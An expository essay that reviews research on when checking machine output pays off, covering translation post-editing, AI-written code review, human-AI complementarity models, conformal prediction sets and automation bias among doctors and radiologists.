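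Correcting a machine translation, or post-editing, is now usually faster than translating from scratch. In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) analysed 90 million words of commercial work by 879 linguists from January 2019 to June 2021. Post-editors processed 66 percent more words per hour on average, which would cut the time for a given text by about 40 percent. The change in speed ranged from a 130 percent gain for English-to-French work to a 7 percent loss for English-to-Swedish.

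Even these averages can mislead. The apparent gain of 18 percent for English to Polish came from a small number of jobs with extremely high recorded speeds. One post-editor supposedly handled 9,721 words in an hour, close to the limit for just reading the source and the translation. In the other 89 percent of jobs, post-editors averaged 520 words an hour, fewer than people translating from scratch. The company also chose which projects to send for post-editing, partly based on how well the machine handled that kind of text, so the gains might be smaller for an arbitrary document.

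Terribile found that the number of characters an editor changed was a poor guide to how fast the editor worked. This makes sense if editors spend much of their time reading and deciding, since a sentence they study for a minute and leave alone counts as no change.

A second linguist revised every text, and did so 38 percent faster after post-editing than after ordinary translation. The post-edited texts may have been better or simpler. Terribile also suggests that revisers may have taken post-edited work less seriously, in which case some of the apparent time saving came from checking less.

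Studies of newer systems mostly find smaller gains, with the same variation between people. Martikainen, Smolander and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care*, followed four translators at a Finnish public health and social care provider who used OpenAI's GPT-4. Post-editing was 14 percent faster than translating from scratch, but individual results ranged from 2 percent slower to 102 percent faster. *Machine translation for language access in government settings* also found a significant time saving, at similar quality, for 27 professionals translating legal documents from English to Spanish. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (2026) reports that trainee translators took 41 minutes with post-editing and 46 without, a difference that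 could be due to chance.

The Finnish translators accepted only 11 percent of the machine's Swedish segments without changes. Under the simple rule, in which the judge redoes everything that is wrong, a machine with that record would hardly ever save time. It did save time because a faulty draft still contains useful parts. For drafts, the term for redoing wrong output should therefore use the repair time instead of h. In the original example, if a repair takes 10 minutes, even the 25-minute check gives a total of 29 minutes, just under the 30 minutes needed by hand.

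Better models bring further gains. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave each of 300 professional translators either one of 13 language models or no help. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made them 12.3 percent faster and improved their grades. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. Although the machines have improved enormously since 1966, the pattern found then still seems to hold: people who do the work slowly gain more from a draft.

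Post-editors may still miss errors that matter. Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, planted serious errors, such as missing negations, in machine translations. Eight professional translators doing ordinary post-editing fixed only 62.5 percent of them. If the judge in the example at the start misses that many, checking saves time only when each missed error wastes less than about 137 minutes, instead of 230.

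Highlighting suspect passages helped the translators fix clearly more of the planted errors, but it didn't make them faster. The highlights probably helped more than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers added them by hand wherever the software had missed a planted error. Several translators said they lost time on false alarms. Sarti and colleagues had already found in *QE4PE* (2025) that highlights did not reliably speed up editing, and that the effect depended on the language and the subject.

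### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers have an advantage over translators because they can run the output and see what happens. Even so, the first well-known trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, based this finding on data from February to June 2025 (METR, 2026). As Liang summarises the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent. Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster.

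These developers resemble the fast translators of 1966. They knew their own code so well that they could do the task quickly by hand, so the AI could save time only if explaining the task and checking the result were even quicker. This is only one possible explanation for the slowdown, and the trial is weak evidence about today's tools.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but later judged the results unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and many participants held back tasks they wanted to do with it. Returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent less, but the range of uncertainty for both estimates included a slowdown. AI probably helped most with the missing developers and tasks, so the real gain is likely to be larger. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's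 *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much.

Companies don't necessarily deliver more software when their programmers work faster. Liang cites a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals in which 75 percent felt more productive with AI, but a 25 percent increase in AI use was associated with 1.5 percent less software delivered and 7.2 percent less stability. The company Faros AI collected records from more than 10,000 developers and found that they wrote more code but their companies delivered no faster. Both findings involve tools from 2025 or earlier, and neither shows that AI caused the problem. A backlog of unreviewed code could explain the pattern, but so could other delays between writing a program and releasing it.

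To apply the cost rule to code, we need to know how long people spend reviewing each change and what share of the changes they accept. Suppose a change would take a maintainer, someone responsible for a project, two hours to write and half an hour to review. If getting the code takes the maintainer no time, reviewing saves time on average as long as more than a quarter of the changes are good enough to accept. This holds only for changes the maintainer would otherwise have written. A stranger might spend only a few minutes on each of twenty changes that nobody asked for, but reviewing them would take the maintainer ten hours and save no work.

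How much people review also depends on how far they trust the code. Researchers cited by The Next Web recommend treating it like a junior developer's work and reviewing everything. That is sensible where a mistake would be serious, but where automated tests cover most of what could go wrong, reviewers can concentrate on the design and on what the tests miss.

### What makes an output cheap to check

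Some outputs come with the evidence needed to check them. If a machine reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm it in seconds, though finding the two factors by hand would take a while. A search result that shows the sentence containing the error code is also quick to check, as is a summary that gives a page number for each claim. But the page numbers only help if the reader turns to the pages, and people often skip even quick checks. Code that comes with tests can be easy to check too, but the tests only cover the cases someone thought to include, and if the AI also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding of the task as the code.

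Omissions are much harder to find, because nothing on the page shows the judge that something is missing. Bar-Hillel hoped that editors who knew only the target language could correct machine translations, and Schwartz tried something close to this in *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*. An expert who knew no French wrote a corrected version of a French scientific article in the expert's own field, working from three machine translations. The expert was confident about 209 of the 241 segments, and a bilingual judge found 202 of those completely correct. The other 32 segments went to a bilingual editor, so only about an eighth of the text needed the scarcer skill.

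That is an impressive result for one editor and one article. But one of the seven confident mistakes was a sentence that had lost a clause. The English was fluent but meant something different from the French, so the expert could not have detected the error from the English alone. Similarly, someone who reads only the summary of a contract can't tell that it leaves out the penalty clause.

Long arguments are also hard to check because spot checks can easily miss an isolated error. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, a judge who examines ten steps at random has only a 10 percent chance of finding it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that ordinary prose makes this worse. The writer knows which evidence supports which claim, but a paper presents everything as continuous text, so every reviewer has to work out the connections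 again. When papers took months to write, the effort kept out some of the careless ones. AI has made plausible papers easy to write without making them correspondingly easy to check.

Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" beside each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a reviewer can examine one link at a time. This takes the author extra work but saves work for every reader. If the blueprint takes two hours to draw up and saves each reviewer half an hour, four reviewers together save as much time as the author spent. But a blueprint can omit an awkward assumption, and the reviewer then has to notice that it is missing.

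Sometimes the judge has to decide before the evidence exists. The Next Web warns that AI-written code arrives faster, but its bugs turn up later and its maintenance costs build up. A program may pass every test today and still be so badly organised that next year's changes take twice as long. Suppose one accepted change in fifty leads to an extra week of repairs a year later. At 40 working hours a week, that adds an average of 48 minutes of work per accepted change, more than the 30 minutes the example task would have taken by hand. Handwritten code causes late problems too, so a fair comparison needs both rates of late failure, and a review on the day the code arrives cannot measure either.

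## When do person and machine together beat the better of the two?

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than the better of the two alone, which is a harder test than whether the machine helps the person. Suppose a person working alone can name the object in a distorted photograph 76 percent of the time, and a machine can do it 85 percent of the time. If the person reaches 82 percent with the machine's help, the person has improved but is still less accurate than the machine alone, so anyone who cares only about accuracy should use the machine by itself.

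How much a person and machine can gain by working together depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.24 × 0.15 = 3.6 percent of the photographs, and a judge who always knew which answer to trust would be right 96 percent of the time. If the person is right only where the machine is also right, choosing between their answers can never beat 85 percent. Real judges fall short of these limits because they sometimes trust the wrong answer.

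### Choosing from a list of two

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, analyse a simple form of this arrangement. A machine ranks n items and shows a person the top k. The person, who also has a ranking of all the items, picks the one they rank highest among those shown. The choice succeeds only if it is the single best item. If k is 1, the machine decides alone, and if k equals n, the person does. Complementarity occurs when a list of some length in between gives a better chance of success than either.

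To calculate the chances, we need to know how often each wrong ranking occurs. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, each additional pair of items in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by the same factor, e^φ, where φ is an accuracy parameter. If φ is 0, every order is equally likely, and if it is large, nearly every ranking is correct.

Suppose there are three items, A, B and C, from best to worst, and φ is 1 for both person and machine, so that each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking about 2.72 times less likely. The correct order ABC gets a weight of 1. ACB and BAC have one wrong pair and get 0.368 each, BCA and CAB have two and get 0.135 each, and CBA has three and gets 0.050. The weights add up to 2.056. Either partner alone ranks A first, and so finds the best item, with probability (1 + 0.368)/2.056, or 66.5 percent.

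The machine now shows the person its top two items. A person choosing between A and B picks A if their own order is ABC, ACB or CAB, which happens 73.1 percent of the time. Between A and C, the person picks A 84.4 percent of the time, because the best item is easier to tell from the worst than from the second best. The table gives the result for each order the machine might produce. Its last column is for a person who takes the machine's order as the truth.

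| Machine's order | Chance | Person chooses between | Independent person picks A | Person who takes the order as truth picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 48.6% | A and B | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| ACB | 17.9% | A and C | 84.4% | 73.1% |
| BAC | 17.9% | B and A | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| CAB | 6.6% | C and A | 84.4% | 26.9% |
| BCA | 6.6% | B and C | 0% | 0% |
| CBA | 2.4% | C and B | 0% | 0% |

We multiply each chance by the independent person's success rate and add up the rows. The pair finds A 69.3 percent of the time, nearly 3 points more than either alone. The person loses 15.9 points by passing over A when the machine ranked it first, but gains 18.6 points by picking A when the machine ranked it second.

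The last column shows an extreme case of anchoring, in which a suggestion that a person has already seen sways their own judgment. This person makes the usual random errors, but around the machine's order instead of the true one, so they add no knowledge of their own. Taking the machine's top item would give a success rate of 66.5 percent. When the machine hasn't ranked A first, this person picks it much less often, which adds only 6.6 points. When the machine has ranked A first, they still reject it often enough to lose 17.9 points. The success rate falls to 55.2 percent.

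Donahue and colleagues prove more general versions of both results for the Mallows model. If person and machine are equally accurate and rank independently, and the machine narrows three or more items to two for the person to choose from, the pair always does better than either alone. If the person takes the machine's order as the truth, the pair always does worse than the machine alone, however accurate either of them is and however many items the person chooses from.

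The proofs match every rescue with a loss by swapping A and the machine's top item in both rankings. Suppose the machine's order is CAB and the person's is ABC, so the person rescues A. Swapping A and C makes the machine's order ACB and the person's CBA, so the person rejects A. The two rankings contain two wrong pairs in total in the rescue and four in the loss, so the rescue is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. In other matches the two are equally likely, but the loss is never more likely. The gain therefore comes from gross mistakes by the machine that an independent person is unlikely to share. Under full anchoring, the swap improves the machine's ranking and leaves the person's ranking equally close to the machine's, so the loss is always more likely than the rescue.

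Most people probably fall between these extremes. In Donahue and colleagues' simulations with five items, the pair could still beat either partner when the anchoring was weak or the list was short. The pattern also held in a different model, where each partner sees every item's value with some random error. Shared information can harm the pair in the same way as anchoring, because it leads the person and the machine to make the same mistakes.

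A more accurate person helps the pair more than an equally accurate machine would. Suppose one partner's accuracy parameter rises to 1.2, so that it finds the best item 71.8 percent of the time alone, while the other partner stays at 66.5 percent. The pair reaches 72.8 percent if the better partner is the person, but only 70.8 percent if it is the machine, which would do better alone. Even the weaker machine puts the best item in its top two 91 percent of the time, so improving the machine can't add much. Most failures happen when the person chooses. With a partner at 66.5 percent, a person does better in the pair than alone if their own accuracy is below about 74.5 percent, while the limit for a machine is about 70.4 percent.

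### Approving or overriding a single answer

When the machine gives one answer, the judge can accept it or redo the task. Suppose a judge overrides 80 percent of the machine's wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones, and the judge's replacement answers are right 80 percent of the time in both cases.

If the machine is 70 percent accurate, it makes 300 errors in 1,000 cases. The judge overrides 240 of these and corrects 192. The judge also overrides 70 of the 700 right outputs and replaces 14 of those 70 with wrong answers. The final total is 878 right answers, so accuracy rises from 70 to about 88 percent.

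A machine that is 98 percent accurate makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases. The same judge overrides 16 of them and corrects about 13 of those, but also overrides 98 right outputs and makes about 20 of those wrong, so accuracy falls to 97.3 percent. The judge is as skilled as before but has far fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil.

To find the break-even point, let p be the machine's accuracy, d the share of wrong outputs the judge overrides, f the share of right outputs the judge overrides, and r the judge's accuracy when overriding. The judge adds (1 − p)dr right answers per case and destroys pf(1 − r). These are equal when

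p = dr/[dr + f(1 − r)].

For this judge, that limit is 0.64/0.66, or about 97 percent. Complementarity also requires the pair to beat the judge alone, who would be right 80 percent of the time, and it does once the machine is more than about 47 percent accurate. The two therefore complement each other when the machine's accuracy is between about 47 and 97 percent.

The same condition can be written as

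d/f > [p/(1 − p)]/[r/(1 − r)].

The judge and machine together beat the machine alone only if the judge overrides a large enough share of wrong outputs compared with right ones. The ratio of those two shares must exceed the machine's odds of being right divided by the judge's. With a machine that is right 98 percent of the time, the odds are 49 to 1 for the machine and 4 to 1 for the judge, so the ratio must be above 49/4, or about 12. The judge's ratio is only 8.

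When the machine is this accurate, overriding fewer right outputs improves accuracy more than catching more errors does. If the judge caught every error but still overrode 10 percent of right outputs, accuracy would be 97.6 percent, still below the machine's. If the judge caught the original 80 percent of errors but overrode only 2 percent of right outputs, accuracy would rise to 98.9 percent.

The calculation assumes that the judge's rates stay fixed as the machine improves, which is optimistic. A better machine's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and people may look less carefully when they rarely find any. If the judge catches only 40 percent of errors, the break-even point drops to 94 percent machine accuracy. It also drops if the judge has to replace a rejected answer with a different one, because rejecting a correct answer then always produces an error. In that case, the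 original judge stops helping once the machine is more than about 86 percent accurate.

Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to maximise. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor assessing a skin photograph. Psoriasis may be more likely than melanoma, but missing a melanoma wastes valuable time, so the doctor may be right to investigate melanoma anyway. A review that lowers accuracy from 98 to 97.3 percent could be worthwhile if it prevents missed cancers and the errors it adds lead only to unnecessary tests.

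### Letting the length of the list vary

A list of fixed length is often too long for an easy case and too short for a hard one. A prediction set avoids this. It is a set of possible answers built to contain the right one with a stated probability, and it can be longer when the machine is less sure. The usual way to build one is called conformal prediction. For a 90 percent set, a common version works like this:

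1. Take a machine that gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and collect 99 examples with known answers that played no part in its training.
2. For each example, subtract the right answer's score from 1. A large result means that the machine gave the right answer little support.
3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and use the 90th as a threshold.
4. For a new case, list every answer for which 1 minus the score is no greater than the threshold.

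Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so any answer that scores at least 0.15 goes on the list. For a clear photograph, the machine may give "dog" 0.95, so the list has one entry. For a blurred photograph, it may give "dog" 0.40, "cat" 0.30 and "bear" 0.20, so the list has three entries.

The method works because a new case from the same source as the 99 examples is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we rank all the results together, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. With n examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The machine's scores don't have to be true probabilities, but poor scores make the lists long or uninformative.

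The 90 percent is an average over many cases, as Hullman and colleagues stress, and some applied papers wrongly present it as a guarantee for the individual patient. If three quarters of cases are easy and their lists contain the right answer 99 percent of the time, the average will be 90 percent even if the lists for the hard quarter contain it only 63 percent of the time. The 90 percent average may also not hold if new cases differ from the examples, which might happen when a hospital starts treating a different population.

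A prediction set also doesn't show how likely each answer is. A doctor who sees "melanoma or psoriasis" can't tell whether the machine assigned them equal probabilities or gave one a much higher probability. Hullman and colleagues argue that this leaves the best way to use a set undefined. Reliable probabilities would let the doctor weigh the chance of each diagnosis against the harm of missing it, while a set is best suited to someone who wants to guard against the worst outcome. Sets are used partly because probabilities that reliable are often hard to obtain.

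### Do prediction sets help people decide?

In an early experiment, people trusted a machine more when it gave them prediction sets, but they were no more accurate. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, showed 18 small photographs to 30 people. Half the people also saw the machine's single best guess, and half saw a set of possible answers. Both groups were right 76 percent of the time, but those who saw sets rated their trust in the machine at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the others.

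Long sets of labels were part of the problem. With one method, a fifth of the sets for this kind of photograph had more than 15 labels. Babbar and colleagues therefore had the machine leave some photographs entirely to the person, which allowed shorter sets for the rest. In a second experiment with 60 people, this raised accuracy from 67 to 76 percent. For three of the 15 photographs, the ordinary set left out the right answer. On those three, people who saw the ordinary set chose one of its wrong labels 93 percent of the time, although they could have chosen a label outside it.

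The researchers had picked the photographs to bring out these differences, so the figures don't show how often sets would help in normal use. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, object that such hand-picking also breaks the sets' statistical guarantee. In their own randomised trial, people identified objects photographed from odd angles, the emotion in online comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They got either no help, a fixed list of three answers, or a prediction set.

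The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often. The prediction sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers depending on the task. People were more accurate with them than with the fixed lists on all three tasks, which is good evidence that adapting the length helps. The participants saw neither the machine's ranking nor its scores, which may have reduced anchoring. Complementarity, however, would require people using the prediction sets to beat the machine's own first guess, which was right 83 percent of the time for objects, 67 percent for emotions and 91 percent for names.

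### Keeping people inside the list

Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' trial could still choose an answer outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people do better without that freedom. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0 percent of the time and the machine 84.8 percent. In one version, participants had to choose from the set, and in another, they could select "Other" and name any category.

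At every competitive setting, people did better when they had to choose an answer from the set. Letting them choose outside it helps when the right answer is missing, but also lets them reject the set when the right answer is there. A later paper by both researchers and two colleagues describes this family of systems as achieving complementarity in such tasks.

The designer still has to choose how long the sets should be. Sets that are too short often leave out the right answer, in which case the person is certain to fail, while sets that are too long do little to narrow the choice. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's method learns the best length from people's answers. It needs fewer answers because it assumes that someone who finds the right answer in a long set would also find it in a shorter one that still contains it.

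The best list of answers to show a particular person may leave out the one the machine rates most likely. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, show this with three labels that have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. Their hypothetical expert never confuses the second label with the third, but often confuses the first with either of them. Shown only the second and third, the expert is right whenever one of them is true, which is 60 percent of the time. Conformal prediction adds labels in order of probability, so it can't produce that list. Its best list contains all three labels and gives 49 percent accuracy.

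Such a list would be a bad idea if the first label were a dangerous disease, because the expert could never diagnose it. Even for ordinary labels, the designer needs to know which ones the expert confuses. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, though in simulations a simple step-by-step search came close to the best list.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a series of decisions. In their game, a fire spreads across a grid of 100 squares, and the player puts out one burning square at a time. A trained program scored every possible move, and players could choose only moves whose scores were close enough to the best. The researchers varied how close the scores had to be, from a setting where the program decided to one where the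 player chose freely.

The 1,600 participants each played ten games. At the best setting, their results were about 30 percent better than those of people playing freely and 2.3 percent better than the program's. Because the program was much better than the people, a human judge might have been expected to make its results worse. The program scored moves from the same game state the players saw, so the players probably helped by making different mistakes rather than by knowing more.

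The 2.3 percent gain may be somewhat too high, because the researchers compared dozens of settings and reported the best. Straitouri and colleagues also acknowledge that a single toy game may not represent other tasks. Still, a well-tuned system should do no worse on average than the better of the program and the person, because the available settings include using either one alone. Tuning it requires feedback on which decisions turned out well, and that feedback can take years to arrive in medicine or hiring.

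Forcing people to choose from the machine's list also prevents them from correcting its omissions. If a change in the cases makes the lists unreliable, people may see the problem but be unable to act on it. A designer could let them choose something not on the list but ask for a reason. This might discourage careless departures while still allowing necessary ones, but it would need to be tested separately.

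Several people could also choose from the same set. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) proposes a method that selects which experts to consult on each case, leaving out those whose first answer falls outside the machine's set. In simulations with recorded answers to photograph tasks, this did better than picking experts at random. But the experts had given those answers without seeing the sets, so the simulations can't show how a group would behave when using the sets.

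### What happens across many experiments

People and machines together have beaten the better of the two in a few carefully designed experiments, but on average they do not. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant difference.

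The results behind the average follow a pattern much like the one in Donahue and colleagues' model. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

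On average, person and machine together did worse than the better of the two when the task was to make a decision. They did significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, perhaps because a draft leaves more room for both to contribute. Only a small share of the results came from creative tasks, so that finding is less certain.

The meta-analysis is partly out of date, because most of its experiments used systems much weaker than today's. In those experiments, the person usually just saw the machine's answer and then made the final decision. If the meta-analysis's pattern still holds, person and machine working this way should beat the better of the two less often as machines get stronger. The fire game shows that a different arrangement can produce a small gain even when the machine is better than the person.

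A later trial with members of the public shows how much can go wrong before anyone judges an answer. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what the problem might be and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would at home. Given the full descriptions, the chatbots' language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and did no better than the people without them.

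People often left out important details when describing the situation to the chatbot, and sometimes failed to use a correct suggestion. Neither Donahue and colleagues' model nor the break-even calculation accounts for the missing details, since both assume that the machine already has the full case. The chatbots in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a machine's score on complete written cases can be a poor predictor of how well an untrained person will do with it.

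Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presents a study in *Science* where the machine did have to gather information. The company's system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. The system and the doctors were scored separately, so these results don't show how well they would do together.

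The override formula gives a rough idea of how well doctors would have to do in such a test. If they were right 36 percent of the time when they overrode the system on the very hard cases, they would have to override its wrong diagnoses almost nine times as often as its right ones to improve on it. On the more typical cases, they would have to do so about 4.5 times as often. The formula may understate the difficulty, because the cases the system gets wrong may be hard for doctors too. But doctors might also do better after reading the system's reasoning than they did alone.

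### What experts may know that the machine does not

Some researchers reply that laboratory tasks understate what experts add. In the photograph experiments, members of the public sorted the same images as the machine into everyday categories. Professionals often know things that are not in the machine's data. Straitouri and colleagues mention a doctor's conversations with patients and a sports scout's impression of a player. De Toni and colleagues note that, without such information, one may argue that complementarity is not worth pursuing.

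A judge who knows something the machine doesn't can be useful even when the machine is very accurate. Suppose a machine gets 950 of 1,000 diagnoses right, and in 20 of the 50 it gets wrong, the patient has told the doctor something decisive that is not in the record. If the doctor overrides the machine only in those 20 cases, and gets them right, accuracy rises from 95 to 97 percent. An experiment that gave the doctor and the machine the same written record would not show this gain.

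The reply is plausible, but it doesn't show that experts improve on machines in practice. Laboratory tasks also leave out interruptions and time pressure, which probably make judges worse. Private knowledge helps only if the expert can tell when it outweighs the machine's answer. If a doctor also overrode 100 of the right diagnoses on a hunch and got a fifth of those wrong, the 20 new errors would cancel out the 20 cases gained.

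If the doctor's advantage is a fact the patient mentioned, the doctor could also type it into the machine. An experiment could separate the value of the doctor's information from the value of the doctor's judgment by comparing the machine's answers from the original record, its answers once the doctor's notes are added, and the doctor's final decisions made with the machine and the notes. If adding the notes accounts for most of the gain, the doctor is more valuable for questioning the patient than for judging the machine's answer. The results from Bean and colleagues make this plausible, since the language models did well with complete descriptions but people got little from them when they had to supply the details themselves.

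## How often do people notice that an output is wrong?

In an experiment with an AI system that grew less accurate over time, only one participant in eight reported the decline without being asked. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI classification to help with each. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 percent accurate in testing, but had set its answers by hand so that it got 90 percent of the first ten recordings right, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

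With the AI's help, participants were right 81 percent of the time on the first ten recordings and 58 percent on the last ten. Half of them also classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly, so the later recordings were probably no harder. On the second, third and fourth sets, participants' final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than their unaided ones. They rejected some of the AI's errors but accepted others that they would have avoided alone.

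There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong one gave the right one. On the last ten recordings, participants rejected 58 percent of the AI's wrong answers. Random guessing would have given 50 percent, and anyone who realised that the system was always wrong could have scored 100 percent by reversing its answers. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

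Following the AI was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right 75 percent of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time. When they disagree, the odds are 0.96 × 0.25 to 0.04 × 0.75, or 8 to 1, that the AI is right. But frequent disagreement was a warning sign. The doctor should expect to disagree with such a system on about 27 percent of the recordings, but would disagree on 75 percent if the system were always wrong. Few participants seem to have concluded from the disagreements that the AI was wrong. Their confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before.

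Schlicker and colleagues list several limitations of their study. More than a third of participants were students, and nobody could examine a patient or see other clinical information. The decline was fast and always came in the same order. For the last ten recordings, the visual display came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so the researchers can't tell how much this mismatch contributed to the result. Real malfunctions may be subtler, and doctors at work are more tired and hurried than participants in a quiet room.

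### Experience and contrary evidence

Experienced specialists follow fewer wrong suggestions than beginners, but they still follow many. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

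| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns cover readings made with a suggestion, so the gap between them reflects the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

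In a smaller experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it, apparently because the unmarked images reassured them.

These experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, not whether it helps overall. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard breast screening or to screening with AI support. According to Sánchez, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the images by 44 percent. A tool can mislead people nearly every time it is wrong and still leave patients better off, if it is wrong rarely enough.

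Doctors may also keep following a wrong AI when the results they see contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

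The physicians treated 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look more accurate than they were. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, because more of the first group got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

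That explanation does not cover the second experiment, in which 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug. The 118 physicians still treated 78 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other, and rated the useless drug at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively. They would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and 8 in the second, and they seem to have credited the drug with these recoveries.

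The participants were anonymous people recruited online who said they were doctors, and nobody had told them that the AI might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to an established classification is often sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease. But that justifies deferring on the early patients better than it justifies the final ratings, which the participants gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

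The results were more encouraging in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people caught most of an AI assistant's wrong recommendations, though they followed some. They were reviewing default judgments, the rulings a court can make when a defendant does not respond, by checking a series of requirements. The assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement. Checking one stated requirement at a time may be easier than judging a faint heart murmur, but this is only one possible reason for the better result.

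### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers usually call this behaviour automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Anchoring would have much the same effect whoever made the suggestion, so the machine may matter less than the name implies.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a machine's authority by keeping the wrong advice the same and changing only its supposed source. In one that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. In another, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, education experts revised a deliberately wrong score for a piece of student work, labelled as either a person's or an AI's. When the original score was too harsh, their revised scores stayed 22 percent further from the objective rating if they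 thought an AI had given it than if they thought a person had. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. So believing that advice comes from an AI sometimes makes people worse at correcting it, but much of the problem would probably remain with a human adviser.

Advice can also sway experts on questions with no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, the specialist had to choose between two defensible methods or interpretations, and the agent made the best honest case for one of them, chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

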